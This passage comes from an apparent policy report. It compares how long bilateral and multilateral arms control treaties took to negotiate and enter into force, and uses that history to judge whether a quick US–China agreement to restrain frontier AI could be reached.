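*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, also looks for a pattern in which arms agreements get ratified. It reports one team's results from a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held in April 2026, using its database of 128 arms control agreements. The team measured the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that have not ratified an agreement. The gap was 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales.

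The team then tested whether three features of an agreement's design predict its gap: the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, so governments that weaken inspections to get a text ratified may gain nothing.

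Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from existing research and individual cases that domestic politics probably matters most. They add that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely it is that a change of government will overturn the conditions in which it was signed. They say ratification in China depends less on a legislature than on strategic calculation and on bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. A US–China agreement could therefore stall in either country for different reasons.

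The study's measure suits bilateral agreements badly, so its finding about them deserves some caution. With two signatories, the gap between signatures and ratifications can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. START II would probably score 0% because both legislatures eventually approved it, though it never took effect. The Iran deal scores 100%, although nobody intended to ratify it. The measure also does not record how many months ratification took. The study found no sign that having only two parties makes domestic approval more likely, but it could easily have missed such an effect.

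### The end of New START

New START allowed the two presidents to extend it once, for up to five years, without another vote in the Senate. They did so in early 2021, moving the expiry date to 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally for one more year. President Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied.

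The treaty expired on schedule, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. The Trump administration said it wanted a better treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and also address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part. As in the 1970s and 1980s, the dispute was about what an agreement should cover, but this time it arose before negotiations began.

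By late September there were still no talks. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Russian president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who expected any negotiation to be very long. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

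A dialogue of that kind is not yet a negotiation. Ten months after New START expired, about as long as that treaty took to negotiate, negotiations on a replacement had not begun. The two governments have not signed a new nuclear arms treaty since April 2010, and neither median reflects that gap.

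## How long large multilateral conventions took, and how the two records compare

Eight multilateral treaties often cited as quick or slow took between three months and eight and a half years to negotiate, compared with two months to nine years for the eight bilateral agreements. The table below uses the same two measures as before, with adoption of the text in place of signature.

| Agreement | What it does | First formal session | Adopted | In force | Negotiating time (months) | Time to force (months) |
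|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | Sets rules for using the oceans | 3 Dec 1973 | 30 Apr 1982 | 16 Nov 1994 | 101 | 251 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction | Feb 1984 | 3 Sep 1992 | 29 Apr 1997 | about 102 | about 158 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Caps tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons | 9 Mar 1989 | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 20 | 44 |
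| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear test explosions | Jan 1994 | 10 Sep 1996 | Never | about 32 | – |
| Landmine convention (Ottawa) | Bans anti-personnel mines | 3 Oct 1996 | 18 Sep 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 11 | 29 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Bans weapons that scatter small bombs | 22 Feb 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | 15 | 41 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Sets standards for arms exports | 12 Jul 2010 | 2 Apr 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 33 | 53 |
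| Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty | Bans nuclear weapons | 27 Mar 2017 | 7 Jul 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3 | 46 |

The dates of entry into force for the arms treaties come from SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a list kept by a peace research institute in Stockholm. The dates when negotiations began are more debatable. The Arms Trade Treaty took 33 months counting from the preparatory committee, but nine counting from the main conference in July 2012. The landmine talks took seven months counting from the first meeting to discuss a draft. The chemical weapons talks took over 12 years counting from 1980, when a working group first met, and CFE took 17 years counting from the start of the failed talks that preceded it.

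Bennett measured how long ten arms control treaties took to negotiate, in whole years. New START was the only bilateral treaty among them. Nine took about three years or less, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about eight. Bennett chose the ten from a list of 35 based partly on how many states had ratified them and how well they had worked, so these are times for successful talks.

### How some conventions took about a year

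The quickest conventions began with states that already agreed on the aim. In October 1996, Canada closed a conference on landmines by inviting every willing government to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that had yet to be negotiated. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 states signed the Oslo Declaration, which committed them to prohibit cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians (Johnson 2013, *Arms control and disarmament diplomacy*). Delegations could still argue over which munitions met that description, but they had already agreed to a ban.

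In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues attribute the speed of the cluster munitions talks to four features: states set the goal first, gave themselves a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and brought campaign groups into the talks. Earlier discussions under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had required consensus and produced no agreement.

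The voting rule decided how the landmine talks ended. In September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay before parts of the ban applied. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the text until it got them. But the conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, so the other delegations refused. The United States gave up on 17 September, and the rest adopted the treaty the next day. This fits Miettinen and Vanberg's model, in which players stop holding out once the others can reach agreement without them.

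A deadline also leaves less time for things to go wrong. Bennett reports that shorter negotiations succeed more often, mainly because there is less time for a government to fall, a crisis to break out or experienced negotiators to move on. But easy agreements would be quick and successful anyway, so a deadline may help a difficult one less than this pattern suggests.

These conventions also avoided settling how to verify compliance, which usually takes longest to negotiate. Bennett classes the landmine, cluster munitions and arms trade treaties as having no verification regime. The nuclear prohibition treaty requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its weapons under an international authority, but leaves the parties to choose that authority later. Its negotiators could therefore finish in a little over three months without working out how to verify the dismantling of a nuclear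 arsenal. The landmine delegations met for a total of about a month, in three conferences of three or four days and one of 18 days.

### Who stayed out

No nuclear-armed state took part in the nuclear prohibition talks. By January 2023, 164 states had joined the landmine convention and 110 had joined the cluster munitions convention. Britain and France had joined both, but according to SIPRI's lists of parties, the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan had joined neither.

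The Arms Trade Treaty did slightly better. China joined, though Russia never signed. The United States signed, but as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, President Trump announced in April 2019 that it would abandon the treaty.

A convention can still affect states that stay outside it. Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster munitions treaty has made using those weapons more damaging to a government's reputation, though they acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have used them openly. This pressure can weaken when a weapon becomes useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine convention since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

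Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They accept that the treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first, but expect its standards to spread. That is a reasonable way to make using a weapon unacceptable. It would not work for a limit on training frontier AI, because the United States and China would have to take part, and they could go on training models while the standard spread. The quick conventions therefore give little reason to think that a broad agreement binding those two countries would also take a year.

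### The consensus rule and the missing fissile material treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-state body in Geneva, is the UN's main forum for negotiating arms treaties and decides everything by consensus. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and most of the nuclear test ban treaty there, but have not concluded a treaty there since.

The rule was the same in the productive years, so it cannot by itself explain the deadlock. According to Bennett's interviewees, states became more willing to use it to block proposals. Until the 1990s, a government that disliked a proposal usually tried to gather allies before blocking it. After that, governments commonly blocked proposals without allies, often to gain a concession on an unrelated matter.

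In March 1995 the Conference agreed to negotiate a treaty to end production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 but produced no text, and the Conference has not been able to restart the committee's work. Bennett attributes the failure to India and Pakistan, each of which thought the treaty would favour the other, and to the expense of verification. Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009, arguing that a halt would lock in India's larger stocks.

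States can get around a blocked consensus by taking a finished text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. After India blocked the test ban text in Geneva in August 1996, Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 the following month. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its final conference, and the Assembly adopted it five days later. This route only helps once most states have agreed on a text, and they have never done so for fissile material. It also cannot make the objectors join.

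### When a convention takes effect

Once states have adopted a text, the wait depends largely on which ratifications it requires.

| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Any 40 | 17 |
| Arms trade | Any 50 | 21 |
| CFE | All signatories | 24 |
| Cluster munitions | Any 30 | 26 |
| Nuclear prohibition | Any 50 | 43 |
| Chemical weapons | Any 65 | 56 |
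| Law of the Sea | Any 60 | 150 |
| Test ban | 44 named states | Never in force |

A rule that accepts ratification by any 40 or 50 states lets willing governments go ahead without the others. The test ban treaty instead lists 44 states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, and takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Some nuclear powers did not want to be bound before India, Pakistan and Israel were. India could not stop the General Assembly from adopting the text, but the list gave it a second veto, and it can still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying.

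By January 2023, 176 states had ratified the test ban, but eight of the 44 whose ratification it needs to enter into force had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification later in 2023, which raised the number of required ratifications still missing to nine.

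A treaty can stall in the same way even if it doesn't name the states that must ratify it. In 1925, states signed a convention on supervising the arms trade that needed 14 ratifications. SIPRI records 16, but the convention never took effect because many governments had made their ratification conditional on that of others. CFE, which needed every signatory to ratify, entered into force within two years, even though the Soviet Union broke up during that time. A revised version that 30 states signed in 1999 had the same rule, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed ratification. Many of the others were waiting for Russia to keep promises about its troops in Georgia and Moldova.

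Drafters of a broad AI convention could limit this risk by naming only the states whose participation is essential. If the convention took effect once the United States, China and any ten other states had ratified it, 150 states could sign, but only the United States and China could each block it alone, as either could with a bilateral treaty.

A treaty may have some of its intended effects before it enters into force. Bennett notes that a preparatory commission has already built much of the test ban's monitoring system, a worldwide network that includes seismometers. Bennett's database, published in January 2025, lists only India, Pakistan and North Korea as having tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had joined it.

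### The two records side by side

| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 8 | 8 |
| Range of negotiating times | 2 to 109 months | 3 to 102 months |
| Median negotiating time | about 20 months | 26 months |
| Median from signature or adoption to entry into force | 11 months | about 35 months |
| Shortest time to force | 2 months | 29 months |
| Median time to force | about 56 months | about 50 months |
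| Never entered into force | 2 | 1 |

As before, agreements that never took effect count as slower than all the others.

The negotiating times on the two lists overlap almost completely. Four agreements on each list took less than 30 months. CFE took less time than SALT I, although it had 11 times as many signatories. START I, the longest negotiation on either list, had two parties.

Bilateral agreements typically took effect about two years sooner after signature than conventions did. The hotline, the Moscow Treaty and New START were all in force within two years of the first formal session, and no convention was. The medians for total time to force don't reflect this advantage, because the bilateral median falls in the wide gap between SALT I, at 35 months, and the INF Treaty, at 78. With so few cases, one more quick treaty would lower it considerably.

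The similar negotiating times are surprising given the trade evidence. If Moser and Rose's estimate held for arms control, a negotiation among 22 states would take about 4.7 times as long as one between two states, or around 93 months based on the median bilateral time, but CFE took 20 months. This does not disprove the estimate, because the conventions and the bilateral agreements dealt with different problems.

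The bilateral treaties mostly limited weapons on which Washington and Moscow thought their survival depended. Bennett finds that other arms control treaties nearly always concern weapons that have lost much of their military value compared with the alternatives. Two governments may take longer to agree on limits to weapons they consider vital than a hundred governments take to agree on limits to less valuable ones. The most reluctant states also stayed out of several conventions, so there was less disagreement to settle than the number of participants suggests.

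Large negotiations can also have fewer real negotiators than members. Bennett's interviewees said that small groups, often chosen by the chair, do most of the negotiating, and that many delegations follow a larger ally they trust. CFE had 22 signatories, but they belonged to two alliances and the treaty set equal limits for each side, so the talks were in some respects closer to a bilateral negotiation than to a convention.

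The two records would probably still look alike if they included failed talks. Adding the fissile material treaty as an unfinished negotiation raises the multilateral median from 26 to 32 months. The bilateral record has failures too, such as the US–Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which Bennett's interviewees said ended because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Adding those talks raises the bilateral median to 30 months. A full count of failures might change this, but nobody has made one.

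### Two subjects negotiated in both ways

Comparing talks on the same subject removes subject matter as a source of difference. From October 1977 to November 1980, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests. By July 1980 they had agreed on much of it, including placing seismic stations on each other's territory and a procedure for requesting inspections. They still disagreed about the arrangements for the stations, including how many Britain should host, and American weapons laboratories and military chiefs opposed a ban. US-Soviet relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration chose not to resume the talks.

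The Conference on Disarmament had about 40 members when it began negotiating a test ban in 1994 and 61 by mid-1996. It had a nearly complete text after about 31 months, while the earlier three-party talks had lasted 37 months without producing one. When the Conference negotiated, the Cold War was over, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and President Clinton wanted a treaty. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also called for a ban by the end of 1996, which gave the negotiators a deadline. Scientists had improved methods of detecting tests in the years between the two negotiations.

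The later talks therefore had advantages unrelated to their size, including the work already done in the earlier ones. Even so, having only three parties could not make up for the lack of political support in Washington. The larger format was not a success either, because its treaty has never taken effect.

Chemical weapons provide a second comparison. On 1 June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing them and cut each country's stockpile to 5,000 tonnes. The two governments never completed the inspection arrangements, Russia struggled to pay for destroying its stocks, and the agreement never entered into force. Meanwhile, their delegations in Geneva were negotiating the worldwide convention, which the Conference adopted 27 months after the bilateral signing. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under the convention in 2017 and the United States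 in 2023.

The bilateral agreement failed partly because both governments came to expect that they would destroy all their chemical weapons under the convention, which gave them less reason to finish a separate deal letting each keep 5,000 tonnes. The bilateral deal had also helped the larger talks by showing that the owners of the two biggest stockpiles were ready to cut them. Bennett credits Bush with further steps in May 1991 to speed up the convention. Because the two sets of talks influenced each other, comparing them cannot show whether bilateral or multilateral talks are faster on their own.

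One delay in the chemical weapons talks, over verification, involved only the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Bennett's interviewees, the United States said it would accept intrusive inspections because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. When the Soviet Union accepted, American negotiators had to reverse their position, which held up that part of the text.

### How much the number of parties explains

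Negotiating time differed much more by verification than by number of parties. Six of the 16 agreements had no verification regime of their own: the hotline, the Moscow Treaty, and the landmine, cluster munitions, arms trade and nuclear prohibition treaties. Their median negotiating time was about eight months. The median for those with a verification regime was 32 months, four times as long. That group has nine agreements, because it excludes the Law of the Sea, which is not an arms treaty. The multilateral median is only 1.3 times the bilateral one.

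Some of that fourfold difference must come from the subject, because governments demand better checks on weapons that matter more to them. Governments can also negotiate verification quickly when much of the work is already done, as with New START. There are too few treaties to separate these influences, but they suggest that a bilateral AI treaty with inspections would probably take longer than a large convention without them.

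Political timing affected both kinds of agreement. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the Uppsala database, which covers arms control since 1817. Wan and colleagues sorted its 128 agreements by type of oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The two tables here show the same concentration, with five of the nine verified agreements (two bilateral and three multilateral) dating from 1990 to 1996.

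Wan and colleagues think such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett's interviewees thought trust mattered less, because rivals sign arms treaties when it suits their interests. The INF Treaty fits the second view better, as the Soviet Union signed it under military pressure. If the same holds for the United States and China, distrust need not rule out a deal, though it would lead them to ask for more verification.

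The Law of the Sea talks were long largely because delegations had to settle fishing, navigation, territorial waters and deep seabed mining as one package, and tried to reach consensus before voting on any of it. The new Reagan administration reopened the seabed terms in 1981 and voted against the text the following year. The convention entered into force only in 1994, after governments agreed to rewrite the seabed terms.

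The number of parties therefore explains little of the difference in negotiating time among these 16 agreements, though it probably matters more among agreements with the same subject and need for verification. It explains more of the later wait for ratification, since collecting dozens of ratifications usually takes longer than getting two. Any AI agreement, bilateral or multilateral, would have the disadvantage that the same frontier model can write software for a hospital or an army. Bennett finds that this mixing of civilian and military uses is perhaps the factor most closely associated with failure in arms control.

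## Treaties drafted by a few states and joined by many

The few states whose participation is necessary can settle a treaty's text among themselves and then open it to everyone else, using inducements or pressure to bring in reluctant states. Accession, or joining a treaty whose text others have settled, can save time because latecomers decide only whether to join. Some people propose a US–China-led agreement on AI that would follow this sequence.

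### The test ban of 1963

The quickest example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the text in ten days, and the treaty took effect less than three months after those talks opened. But the three countries had been arguing about a test ban for years before that.

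In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. They proposed 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships, along with aircraft flights. Inspectors would also visit sites where the instrument readings could have come from either an underground explosion or an earthquake.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the three nuclear powers opened formal negotiations on 31 October 1958 and soon disagreed about these inspections. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three a year on its territory, while the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the Soviet resistance to a fear that spies among the inspectors would discover how much Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal. New American data showed that the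 1958 methods were worse at identifying explosions than the experts had believed, which strengthened the case for inspections. The conference adjourned in January 1962, after 39 months, without a treaty. An 18-nation committee took up the subject that March and reached the same impasse.

Leaving out underground tests removed the problem, because each side could already detect the other kinds with its own equipment. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Moscow rejected that proposal, and the following year it rejected a ban covering all three environments. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted such a ban on 2 July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had made both sides keen to ease tensions. Averell Harriman, who led the American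 delegation, thought Khrushchev also wanted a treaty that nearly every country would join, to isolate China, his rival in the communist movement.

When the talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had previously offered. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Harriman and his British counterpart saw no use in arguing, so they recorded their preference for a complete ban and accepted the partial one. The Soviet draft named France as an original signatory, but at the same meeting Khrushchev agreed to drop France once Harriman accepted that it should join later. The final text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, required all the original parties to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so President de Gaulle could have blocked it if France had been one of them.

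Opening the treaty to all states caused a dispute because Washington recognised the Chinese government in Taipei and Moscow the one in Beijing. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman reports warning the Soviet foreign minister that the United States would under no circumstances accept Beijing's accession. The negotiators avoided the problem by having all three governments receive ratification papers, so that a state could file with one that recognised it.

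The delegations initialled the text on 25 July and ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. Other states began signing within days of the ministers. *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists Afghanistan's signature on 8 August. By 2003 the treaty had 124 parties.

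The negotiations took three weeks counted from July 1963, or 57 months counted from October 1958. The same three governments failed to agree in 39 months and then succeeded in ten days, so the number of parties cannot explain the difference. The narrower ban made agreement easier, but Moscow had already refused a narrower ban twice, so the change in political conditions probably mattered at least as much.

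### What the speed cost

Underground testing continued for three more decades. Kennedy won American military chiefs' support by promising them an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's nuclear lead, because the United States was better at testing underground (Cameron, 2020, *What History Can Teach*). With the most visible explosions gone, public pressure for a complete ban weakened, and states did not adopt one until 1996.

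France and China also stayed out. De Gaulle said the agreement would not divert France from acquiring the same weapons as the other powers, according to Time's *Cold War*. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists 50 French and 23 Chinese atmospheric tests. Four of the French tests came before the treaty, and the other 69 tests came after it.

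The treaty still greatly reduced fallout without France and China, because its three parties had done most of the testing. In 1962 alone, the four nuclear powers of the time had set off 178 explosions, including underground ones. Kennedy had also hoped that the treaty would help stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. That required China to join, and China tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

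### Three later treaties

Washington and Moscow used versions of the same method for three more treaties, but gave other states a chance to change the text before signature.

The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon. A UN legal subcommittee with 28 members began merging the drafts that July, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in December. Developing countries obtained a clause stating that space exploration should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. The treaty needed ratification by five countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and entered into force in October 1967.

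The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and commits every other party to do without them. The United States presented a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed a month later. They disagreed mainly over how far West Germany could share in NATO's nuclear weapons. According to Cameron, they settled the dispute in late 1966. The United States quietly abandoned a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding a ban on existing arrangements for training allies to deliver American bombs.

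The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspections left blank. Other states then secured an article on disarmament, which the drafts had mentioned only in the preamble. That article is weak because it requires the parties to pursue negotiations but not to conclude them. These states also secured an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, and the treaty took effect in March 1970.

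Britain wrote the first full draft of the Biological Weapons Convention in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons and did not drop this demand until March 1971. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and non-aligned states obtained a firmer promise of further talks on chemical weapons. The General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971, but it did not enter into force until March 1975, partly because the US Senate took until December 1974 to approve it. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of it.

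| Treaty | Drafters agree a common text | Other states amend and endorse it | Endorsement or signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 10 days, or 57 months from October 1958 | No such stage | 2 months |
| Outer Space | 5 months, together with the next stage | – | 10 months |
| Non-Proliferation | 24 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| Biological Weapons | 25 months | 4 months | 39 months |

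For the NPT and the biological weapons treaty, the leading drafters took about two years to agree with each other, and the other states took less than a year to amend and endorse the result. Presenting a finished text, as in 1963, would therefore have saved four to ten months. That saving would be worthwhile if AI capabilities double every few months, but fewer states might join a treaty they could not amend. Without the disarmament article, for instance, some governments might have refused to sign the NPT.

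Having a few states draft the treaty was not reliably faster than open negotiation either. From the first full draft or session to endorsement, the three later treaties took 5, 34 and 29 months, while the eight multilateral conventions compared earlier took a median of 26 months.

### Who joins freely, who needs a side deal and who stays out

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) models how the nuclear powers recruited other states. It treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer and every other state as a seller of the right to build nuclear weapons. Each seller has one local rival that might also build them.

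Suppose a state gives up nuclear weapons while its rival builds them. It loses *z*, which is larger the more intense the rivalry, but receives a reward *a* for joining. If it stays out and builds them too, it pays the building cost *c* and suffers a penalty *d* from the nuclear powers. It joins if −*z* + *a* is at least −*c* − *d*, so the smallest reward that will bring it in is

*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

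The condition is the same if the rival also joins. A state with a dangerous neighbour therefore needs a larger reward for joining, and a state that would struggle to afford a bomb needs a smaller one.

The nuclear powers can offer every state the same reward in one treaty or negotiate a separate deal with each. Thompson and Verdier explain the trade-off in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. The reward in a single treaty has to be large enough to persuade the most reluctant member, so all the others get more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this, but the nuclear powers have to negotiate each one.

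In a hypothetical example, five states, A to E, need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30 respectively to join. The nuclear powers gain 15 from each state that joins, and each treaty or deal costs 4 to negotiate.

| Arrangement | Rewards | Negotiating costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for A, B and C | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Separate deals with A, B and C | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| One treaty for A, B, C and D | 40 | 4 | 44 |
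| Separate deals with A, B, C and D | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| One treaty for A, B and C, and a side deal with D | 19 | 8 | 27 |

The treaty is the cheapest way for the nuclear powers to bring in A, B and C. Improving its terms enough to attract D would mean paying 10 to all four, so the nuclear powers do better to leave the treaty unchanged and privately offer D more. Bringing in D this way costs them 14, which is less than the 15 it is worth to them. E would cost 34, so they leave it out.

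A penalty for staying out lowers all these required rewards. If each outsider loses 2, the rewards fall to 0, 0, 1, 8 and 28. The total for the treaty and D's side deal then falls from 27 to 19, though punishing E also places a burden on the nuclear powers.

States may also join and then cheat. Verdier calculates that the penalty for being caught must be at least *d* + *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that cheating goes undetected. The fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) is 1 if half of all cheating goes undetected and 9 if nine-tenths does, so poor monitoring makes reluctant states much harder to include safely.

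Countries' decisions on the NPT broadly fit the three groups. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which had little interest in nuclear weapons, ratified early. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb. The United States stopped the purchase by threatening to cut off supplies for a reactor and promising to keep its troops in South Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

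Verdier also tested the model on 157 countries using Cox regression, the method Moser and Rose used for trade talks. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised a country's rate of joining by 71%, while a long-running rivalry lowered it by 41%. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford nuclear weapons, also joined more slowly.

These results depend on treating Latin America separately. Members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, joined more slowly despite their guarantee, and Verdier has no firm explanation for this. Without an adjustment for them, neither guarantees nor rivalries had a statistically significant effect. Many guarantees were also older than the NPT, so some of the countries with one may have been likely to join anyway. The evidence supports sorting states by how much they would give up by joining,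 but it gives weaker support to the claim that side deals caused them to join.

### Resentment and late bargaining

States left out of the drafting may resent the terms. Two days after ministers signed the test ban, China's ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that it would strengthen a nuclear monopoly. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he asked how a few powers could decide matters affecting all humanity. China called for a conference of all heads of government instead. *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, called the treaty "a big fraud".

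A seat in the talks might not have changed China's mind, since it was already building a bomb and the treaty would have made testing one harder. But states that accepted nuclear restraint had complaints too. Cameron writes that both members and non-members of the NPT worried that the superpowers were beginning to run the world together. Bennett's interviewees described a lasting sense of betrayal among smaller states, which believe the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain, including the promise to pursue disarmament. Bennett says negotiators still raise this grievance routinely.

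Joining later also gave states little power to change the test ban. Any amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties. In 1988, Mexico, Indonesia and four other members proposed extending the ban to underground tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States made clear it would block any amendment.

The last states to join can sometimes win the largest concessions. Verdier's model rules this out by assuming that the nuclear powers make offers that others can only accept or refuse, but in practice reluctant states bargain. Ukraine promised in May 1992 to join the NPT and give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, but it joined only in December 1994, after Belarus and Kazakhstan. By then it had secured reactor fuel, American aid and written security assurances. Russia would not let START I take effect until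 Ukraine joined the NPT, which gave Ukraine more leverage.

A side deal can also upset the states that have already agreed. In the *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered as the Moscow talks ended, Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. Three days earlier, George Ball, a senior State Department official, had warned against such help in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*. He thought the Soviet Union would probably tolerate a French test but not American help that gave France the same knowledge. He expected that China would then press Moscow for similar help and that the deal would also cause trouble with West Germany. In August, Ball (1963) added in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. The simple model leaves out the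 effects on other parties, so it probably makes side deals look less harmful than they are.

### Pressure from a working core

The founders do not have to win over every outsider at the start. Once an agreement is working, they can make staying out less attractive, as the penalty does in Verdier's model. Bennett finds that states join existing treaties mainly for security, but also for diplomatic and economic benefits and for their standing.

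The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) suggests that pressure to join a treaty depends more on what the core states do than on how many countries have joined. Countries were no more likely to ratify the NPT when more others had already done so. Enforcement by the main suppliers of nuclear technology seems to have mattered more. Between 1977 and 1991, the suppliers disagreed about exports and stopped coordinating their controls, and countries joined at about half the rate of the years before and after. The suppliers revived the controls in the early 1990s and countries began joining faster again, but the Cold War ended at about the same time, so the controls may explain only part of the increase.

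Pressure can also influence states that never join. Australia and New Zealand, both parties to the test ban, took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. In 1974, 11 years after the treaty took effect, France announced that it would move its tests underground.

The NPT's most reluctant members took even longer to join. France and China joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, nearly three decades after the treaty entered into force. Some reluctant states also joined without giving up their nuclear ambitions. North Korea joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union made it a condition of supplying reactors, then built nuclear weapons and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

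## How concentrated frontier AI is and the argument for a fast deal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a text that two governments settled between themselves. The United States and China dominate frontier AI, and some people argue that they could agree to restrain it in the same way, and quickly. The argument has four premises:

1. A few actors control frontier AI.
2. Fewer parties reach agreement sooner.
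3. The governments concerned can make their developers comply.
4. A deal among them would hold long enough to be useful.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if another country could match the leaders within a year, a quick deal between two governments might help for only that year.

The trade and arms control records covered earlier give mixed evidence on whether fewer parties reach agreement sooner. Later sections examine whether governments can bind their developers, which depends on law and the companies' bargaining power, and how long a deal would hold, which depends on how quickly others can catch up. It is easier to establish whether a few actors control the frontier, because researchers have counted most of them.

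### Counting the actors

The numbers below are for late 2025 or 2026. Most come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI companies, chips and data centres.

| Layer | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of leading models | About 11 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and six Chinese firms |
| States that host them | 2 | United States and China |
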